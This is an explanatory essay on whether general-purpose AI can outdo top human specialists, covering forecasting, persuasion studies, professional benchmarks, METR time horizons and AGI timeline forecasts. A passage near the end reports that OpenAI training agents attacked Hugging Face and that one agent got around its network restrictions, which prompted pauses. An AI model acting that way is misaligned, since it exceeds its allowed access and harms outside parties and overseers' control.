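In mathematics, programming and security exercises, unlike in most work, a machine can test quickly, cheaply and with little doubt whether an attempt succeeded. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof, a timing test shows whether a program runs faster, and a simulated network records how far an intruder got.

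Developers gain from this twice. An automatic score lets a model practise an enormous number of times in reinforcement learning. A check also turns rare successes into dependable ones. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 3% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If the answers can be checked, the check identifies any successes, and the failures cost money but mislead nobody. Without a check, someone has to read all 100 drafts to find the three or so good ones, which may take as much skill as writing one. A client who receives a single draft has a 3% chance of getting a good one.

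So these victories are weaker evidence about law, management or medicine than the difficulty of the problems suggests. One of the OpenAI researchers behind the 2025 olympiad model told Scientific American that the tasks people associate with AGI "won't be easy to judge as correct or not". The strong correlations between benchmarks don't remove this doubt, because most benchmarks also have answers a program can mark.

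Some mathematicians would add that a computer check covers only part of their subject. When Alpöge asked Claude to write out the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in words, it produced 250,000 pages that he called an "unreadable travesty", according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He released only the code. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London told the Financial Times that mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as that it is. Claude did better than every specialist at producing a proof that a computer can check, but far worse than a competent lecturer at explaining it.

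The range of answers that can be checked can grow. Until recently, translating a research proof into Lean took so much expert labour that mathematicians mostly did it for old results. AI systems now do much of the translating, so computers can check new research too. Lean still can't confirm that a formal statement means what people intended. That was easy to settle for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained an agreed definition and the checkers confirmed that Alpöge's matched it, but nobody has written such a definition of good legal advice.

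## Results against top specialists where people or events decide

Outside mathematics and computing, a program usually can't be used to check whether an answer is good. Events show whether a forecast was right, and people judge whether an argument was convincing or a report was worth paying for. Some sceptics think trained people already perform about as well as possible in a few of these fields, so no AI could beat them by much, however far developers scaled it.

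### The argument that some fields have a ceiling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. They accept that machines easily beat people at games like chess, which they attribute to speed. But they think that in many other fields most of the remaining error is "irreducible" because it comes from randomness in the world. This randomness limits how accurate anyone can be, and they think "human performance is essentially near that limit".

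They then predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams and especially people with simple automated tools, at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

For forecasting, the idea of a limit has a precise form. Researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If the event's true chance is q, the average score is

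expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when p equals q. The first term remains however good the forecaster is. For an event with a 90% chance, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.09 and one who says 80% expects 0.10. If top forecasters are already that close to the limit, an AI can barely improve on their scores.

The weak point is that q depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a party wins half of all elections of a certain kind. Someone who knows only this can do no better than forecast 50%, with an expected score of 0.25. Someone with good polls may know that the party's chance this time is 90%, which lowers the expected score to 0.09. The best human score therefore doesn't show where the limit is, because a system that reads more than any person can have a lower limit.

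*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response from 2026, makes a related objection, using the example of predicting protein shapes. Human methods had stalled at an accuracy of about 40%, and AlphaFold reached about 90%. This shows that a plateau in human performance need not be the limit of what is possible. But a protein has a definite shape to find, whereas the result of an election may be undecided until people vote.

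### Forecasting

Superforecasters are people who consistently come top in forecasting tournaments. In 2015 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Ordinary forecasters were nowhere near the limit of accuracy, so any argument that people are close to it has to be about superforecasters.

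The Forecasting Research Institute compares superforecasters with AI systems on a benchmark called ForecastBench. In its *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). The institute extended the trend and expected parity in late 2026. Parity came slightly early, and by July 2026 several systems were too close to the superforecasters for the data to show which was better, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

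The best system came from the start-up Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap as big as the observed one 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, which is weaker support for calling them equal to the superforecasters. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated statistics such as share prices, and by July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on these in a preliminary table. Market questions come from websites where people bet on or forecast events, and more often need judgement about one-off situations. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named entry had done before.

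*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. The superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and rarely updating their forecasts. The institute estimates by extrapolation how they would have done on later questions, and accepts that these estimates become less reliable with time. Good Judgment also cites randomised trials in which teams of forecasters beat individuals. This seriously weakens ForecastBench as evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they singled out teams.

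On market questions, parity between Cassi's system and the superforecasters means that both did about as well as the current market price, which entrants can see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 forecasters with the price and found that 442 had done worse. None had reliably done better after allowing for the number of tests. (If all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck.) Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to reliably beating the price. Parity of this kind is what we would expect if there is a ceiling on forecasting accuracy and the price is already near it, but also if the entrants mostly copied the price.

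Metaculus, a forecasting website, has come closer to testing the prediction directly. In each of four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes. The humans won every time. The AI teams' scores relative to the humans were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), and only the second of these could easily be due to chance. The scores compare the logarithms of the probabilities each side gave to the actual outcomes. A score of −20 means roughly that the AI team typically gave the true outcome 18% less probability than the humans did.

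But the last of those contests took place more than a year ago. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027, and in May the professionals still led the individual models on its leaderboard. Those models work from a simple standard prompt, while the start-ups' systems add software that searches the news, runs several models and combines their answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that this software is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

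These more elaborate systems have done well in open competition. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, beating hundreds of entrants on questions such as whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. A year earlier, Metaculus's own bot had finished 37th out of 551.

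A win like this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a tournament with hundreds of entrants and a limited number of questions rewards luck as well as skill, and the best humans may not enter. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen, describes such wins as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but that was the sixth-best return in the exchange's history, and people are hearing about it because it went so well. The rival start-up FutureSearch has reported a 6% gain since June on $100,000, which is probably a better guide to what these systems usually earn.

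The same forecaster used to think that AI lacked the feel people get from experience for how things tend to go, and now thinks this matters less. People often rely on judgement because the proper analysis would take too long, but an AI can do a week's research in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Extra information of this kind lowers the limit on the Brier score.

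Humans can use AI as well. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant running GPT-4 Turbo improved their accuracy by 24–28%. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed their humans "simple" tools, and it isn't clear whether a chatbot counts. If it does, the contest is between an AI and a person using an AI, and the person can win only by adding something. In chess, people could do that for a while. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says this ended around 2013.

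Good Judgment's best example of a human edge comes from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, its superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system tested by the Financial Times was below 90% for a time. The Fed did cut rates, but a 92% forecast would have had a Brier score only 0.0064 worse than theirs, so one such meeting is very weak evidence of a human edge.

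AI may be weakest at the forecasts that matter most to governments. A politician wants to know how a policy would change the crime rate, not just what the crime rate will be. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, but that specialists at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought it worse than top superforecasters on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Answers to such questions are hard to score because only one of the possible scenarios happens.

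Long-range questions have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it gave a chance of 7%, and it will be another 14 years before anyone can check how good that forecast was. On short-range questions, a developer can instead give the system a snapshot of the news from a past date, see how well it forecasts events that have since happened, adjust it and try again. Human forecasters can't practise repeatedly on the same question this way because they can't forget the outcome.

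Taken literally, the forecasting prediction still holds, because no AI has clearly beaten a well-equipped team of top forecasters on geopolitical questions. The reason behind it looks much weaker than it did in 2025. Individual models trailed superforecasters by 0.02 that October, and the best systems had closed the gap within a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests a simple test over the next year or two. If people are near a real limit, AI scores should level off at or just above the human level. Otherwise, they will keep improving.

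### Persuasion

Persuasion is a cleaner case, because a large experiment has compared AI with people who have a strong claim to be experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) held nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 paid survey participants. In three of their four studies, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them. Participants weren't told which it was, and they rated the proposal again afterwards. The researchers measured every persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

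| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained over the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They became wordier and made more factual claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human reliably did better than the AI. The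 AI systems were ordinary general-purpose models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, prompted to persuade by giving information.

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the restricted AI made about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones.

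The AI may therefore have been no better at arguing than a good debater, only faster. But speed still counts, because a campaign that wants to win votes by text message has no reason to slow its AI down. This also undermines the ceiling argument. Narayanan and Kapoor attributed AI's superiority in chess to speed and thought persuasion was different, but speed also explains the AI's advantage in text conversations.

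Changing an opinion about policy isn't acting against one's own interest, so these three studies don't test exactly what was predicted. The fourth comes closer. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Giving money away is against a person's financial interest, but most donors presumably think it worthwhile, and a few pence is a small sacrifice. A proper test would involve persuading people to hand their savings to a fraudster, which no ethics committee would approve.

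The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The extra willingness to donate had disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that everything took place in writing between strangers. A barrister in court or a doctor who has known a patient for years has advantages that are missing from a written chat.

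### Paid professional work

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the kind of work most specialists are paid to produce for clients and employers. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or producing an engineering drawing. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's version with a human's without knowing which was which.

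When OpenAI published the benchmark in autumn 2025, graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for its own GPT-5.4. Each comparison is with one experienced professional, who need not be outstanding. Suppose that quality varies among professionals along a bell curve, and that the model's work varies by the same amount from task to task. If the model won 83% of the time, its average would be about 1.35 standard deviations above theirs, ahead of 91% of them. In a profession of a million people, nearly 90,000 would still be better. The true number is probably higher, because the 83% includes ties.

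GDPval also gives the model a clear brief with the necessary files and asks for one finished document. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Half had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In October 2025 the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

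That figure is too old to show where AI stands now, and later models have done better. The gap between the two tests still matters, with one result near 50% and the other near zero in the same season. Some of the gap comes from file types, since AI agents were much worse at producing 3D models than spreadsheets. Project length also contributes. If all 30 parts of a project have to be acceptable, a system that gets each part right 95% of the time will deliver an acceptable project 21% of the time. At 88% per part, it will succeed about 2% of the time. A specialist notices the broken part and fixes it before the client sees it, and for many projects this reliability is most of what the client pays for.

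### Medicine

General-purpose models have begun to beat doctors at diagnosis from written records. In a study published in *Science* in 2026, Peter Brodeur, Adam Rodman and colleagues gave an OpenAI reasoning model the notes on real patients at a Boston emergency department. Using only the notes from the first assessment, the model named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for about two-thirds of the patients, while two experienced hospital physicians did so for about half. The graders didn't know which answers came from the model. However, the physicians were generalists, and they had only the same notes, whereas in a real emergency department they would have seen the patient.

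Specialists have done better against AI in radiology, at least until recently. In *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta et al., 2025), qualified radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of 50 scans chosen for difficulty, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% a couple of months later, so the ranking may not last. The scans are also a small sample of a radiologist's work.

Employment figures are poor evidence of whether AI can surpass specialists, though people often cite them. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously overtake them, a forecast he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to Prospect. This is good evidence that he was wrong about employment.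 But radiologists' jobs could grow even if AI read scans better than they do, because faster reading can increase the number of scans that doctors order, and hospitals need a person to take legal responsibility. The 250 models are also mostly specialised systems, so their use is weak evidence about whether one general system could do the job.

### Laboratory and research work

Jasper Götting and colleagues (2025) built the *Virology Capabilities Test* from 322 questions about the kind of practical laboratory problems that researchers normally learn to solve from experience. Each virologist answered only questions within their own specialism and could use the internet. Few other tests match specialists to their own fields so carefully. The virologists averaged 22%, while OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, scored 44% and did better than 94% of them.

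Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) tested in a randomised trial whether AI advice helps beginners in the laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on a series of basic procedures, half with access to leading AI models from mid-2025 and half with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to favour either group. Those with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual steps, but the models had no dramatic effect.

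The trial tested beginners advised by an AI, not an AI working alone, and newer models may be better teachers. But handling cells takes practice that written advice doesn't replace, and a system that only produces text can't handle cells itself. Most of this skill is never written down, so developers also have little data on it for training.

Research on AI requires no physical work, so this obstacle disappears. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the results and rejected both. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard on rivals to their own work, but a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

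Anthropic had reported a far better result in April 2026, on a problem with a numerical score. The task was to find a way to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, and the score was the share of the performance lost to weak supervision that a method recovered. Anthropic's researchers had reached 23% in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the best method on one of its full-scale models, it produced no significant improvement.

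The agents beat Anthropic's researchers where they could try something, see its score and try again hundreds of times. People had chosen the problem and designed the score, which turned out to be an imperfect measure of what they wanted. In the Kirgis study the agents had no score to improve, so they had to decide for themselves which results were worth having, and experienced researchers judged that they fell short at this.

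## How long it might take

People who expect a general-purpose AI to surpass every specialist often add that it will do so "given enough time". This makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because if no such system exists in 2040, or in 2140, they can still say that not enough time has passed.

A small calculation shows how little the phrase commits anyone to. Suppose that in each year without such a system, there is a chance h that one arrives. The chance that it arrives within T years is

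1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is 2% a year, the chance is 18% over ten years and 87% over a century. If h is 20%, the chance is 89% over ten years. Both approach certainty as T grows, so people who expect the system by 2030 or around 2060 can all accept the phrase. A critic who denies it would have to argue that h shrinks towards zero, because progress stops for good or because some fields contain things no machine can learn.

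A testable prediction needs a date, a condition on continued progress, a list of fields and a way to judge each one. For example, one could predict that if the computation used to train the largest models at least triples each year, then by the end of 2035 one general-purpose system will outdo the ten best specialists in at least 90 of 100 named occupations, as judged blind by other specialists. The numbers are arbitrary, but anyone could check the result in 2036. Without the condition, the prediction could fail because of a war or a ban on training, and we would learn nothing about what AI can do.

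### METR's time horizon

Most arguments about dates extrapolate a trend that the nonprofit METR measures. METR tracks a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need, and it indicates how hard the task is. An AI that succeeds typically finishes several times faster than a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. With t as the human time for a task, the curve is

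p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

H is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals H, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or about one every five months. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

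METR has revised these figures several times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, which lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the 320 minutes is probably a little high.

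The latest values are also very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones it had. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so we can learn little from the May figure for Mythos Preview beyond its lower bound.

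Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's first estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That last figure is not a reliable estimate, because it lies far outside the data. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, since measuring them would take many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on its choice of method. Hospitals and law firms care about reliability near 99%, but we have almost no measurements of it.

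Two outside analyses tested the method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons themselves were much less robust, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, so a trend line through those years may overstate how fast they were improving.

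### Why a long horizon is not parity with top specialists

METR times skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average as they work on an unfamiliar task, and compares them to new hires or freelancers. Somebody who already knows the project might be up to ten times as fast, so a 16-hour task could take them less than two hours. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin makes the harsher objection that the human sample is tiny and biased towards METR's own peers, and that many of the tasks are unrealistic.

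Even with a perfect sample of skilled workers, the scale would have a deeper problem because it measures only how long tasks take people. Most professionals could not do some kinds of work however long they had. An average mathematician given 50 free years would almost certainly not prove the Riemann hypothesis, so that task has no human completion time and cannot be placed on the scale. A model could finish anything a typical engineer can finish in a year and still fall short of the best engineers.

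Time horizons also differ between fields. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers others, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and finds similar exponential trends at different levels. METR expects horizons across all paid work to range over several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a thousandth of another's is about ten doublings behind. That is more than three years at four months per doubling, and nearly six at seven months.

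The clearest evidence of a gap between AI's performance on tests and in paid work comes from AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

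A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months at a doubling every four months, so by itself it would only delay the crossing. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts. This matters more, because the gap will keep widening if the slow growth continues. But four months is a short period, and researchers may be giving newer models harder jobs of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

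METR published an update on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored the designs found none useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress continued at an exponential rate on work that a computer can check. These results fit earlier comparisons with specialists, in which AI has done best on work that is easy to check.

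### What the forecasters are forecasting

Published dates run from 2027 to 2050 and later, partly because forecasters have different events in mind.

The AI Futures Project, whose milestone comes closest to the claim about humans, has changed its dates a lot. In its first scenario, published in April 2025, AI passed the human level in mid-2027 and reached superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025 the project's new model forecast an automated coder, which writes software almost without help, in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026). Two months later the forecasters judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had expected, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

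In November 2026 they returned to shorter timelines. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes them as expecting a superhuman AI researcher, able to take over AI research, in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive before 2028. An AI that can take over AI research can presumably also write the code, so their 2031 forecast for the automated coder no longer holds. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

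A forecast that moves four years later and then back again within 20 months should have wide error bars. Other forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. Using data up to April 2026, one group expected the length of task that models could do without writing out their reasoning to pass seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

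*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as an AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' two answers together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the chance reaches 50% later than that, though people often quote the 2050 date without its condition. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

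AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, gives 2042 for machines that outdo human workers at every task. In July 2026, the crowd on Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To count as weakly general, an AI must pass tests that include a school mathematics exam and an old video game. A general AI system must pass harder tests and also assemble a model car.

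| Forecast | What the AI has to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Take over AI research | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass a set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass harder tests and build a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | Outdo workers at every task | 2042 |
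| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave an even chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For machines being able to fully automate every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116. These answers are 69 years apart, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

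Definitions can't explain the whole spread, though. The AI Futures Project's milestone is in one respect harder than the Forecasting Research Institute's, because top experts are far above the 90th percentile, but the project expects its milestone decades sooner. Some of this gap may come from the difference between "virtually all" and "every", since one especially difficult occupation could delay for years a milestone that requires "every". Most of it seems to come from disagreement about how much AI will speed up its own development.

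### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence on that question so far is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it stresses that this is very uncertain.

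How much a speed-up of two shortens the wait depends on what happens to it next. Suppose that surpassing the specialists needs six more years of progress at the old pace. If s(x) is the speed after x years' worth of that progress, the calendar time is

time = ∫₀⁶ dx / s(x)

At a constant speed of 2, it would take three years. If the speed doubles with every two years' worth of progress, because better models do more of the research, it would take about 15 months. If the speed halves at each of those steps, because the remaining problems get harder, it would take about ten years. All three scenarios are compatible with a speed of 2 today.

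There are several reasons to be cautious about the study. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes the work harder to check, but says publishing the details could help others go faster. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

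Still, the result surprised people who study the question closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Anthropic plans stricter security once it reaches a threshold of two years of progress in one. In August it said its models had not reached that threshold, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* By November, it was saying in the documents for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently" do so, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. The writer of that piece works at OpenAI and thinks the debate about self-improvement has become extreme and oversimplified.

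For now, AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers. METR found that people still direct the research, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous work will matter more soon. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. A twelvefold gain for individuals would also be consistent with a twofold gain for the company if AI does not speed up a large share of the work, as in Amdahl's law.

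When METR measured AI agents working alone, the gains were small. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost about $2,500 of human work. Six AI models started from a recent record with up to $10,000 each. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. METR calculates the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same gain, below which the AI is the better buy. It came out between nothing and $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought most of the agents' ideas were usable but many were unoriginal. Newer models may do better, though the November finding that METR's staff had no use for any AI-designed test suggests that choosing what to work on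 is still a weakness.

### Data, power, chips and pauses

People who expect slower progress usually cite physical limits. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave later dates in large part because it included shortages of electricity and chips and delays in building data centres. METR, by contrast, saw no evidence at Anthropic that algorithms, computation or data would be a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

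Another argument is that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computation. A developer who raises that share from 1% to 50% gets 50 times as much reinforcement learning from the same budget, but can then at most double it without spending more. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and computation, also expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The slowdown had not shown up in Anthropic's internal scores by October 2026, but both forecasts allow for it to start in 2027.

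Faster research at AI companies would not by itself produce good training data for fields with no clear test of success, so those fields could still lag behind software.

Companies can also choose to pause training, as two briefly did in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. In September, an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions during training. The company then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had been released, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

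Halts of this length barely affect a forecast. If horizons double every four months, two weeks without progress leaves them about 8% shorter than they would have been. A slowdown across the whole industry would affect the forecast far more, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, did not. Amodei then proposed legislation, and OpenAI suggested that one way to measure the pace is to track its models' perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss).

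A long pause would also make the forecasts harder to judge. The AI Futures Project's dates for 2027 apply only if nobody deliberately slows down. If the companies agreed to stop and there was no superhuman researcher by the end of that year, that would not show the forecasters were wrong.
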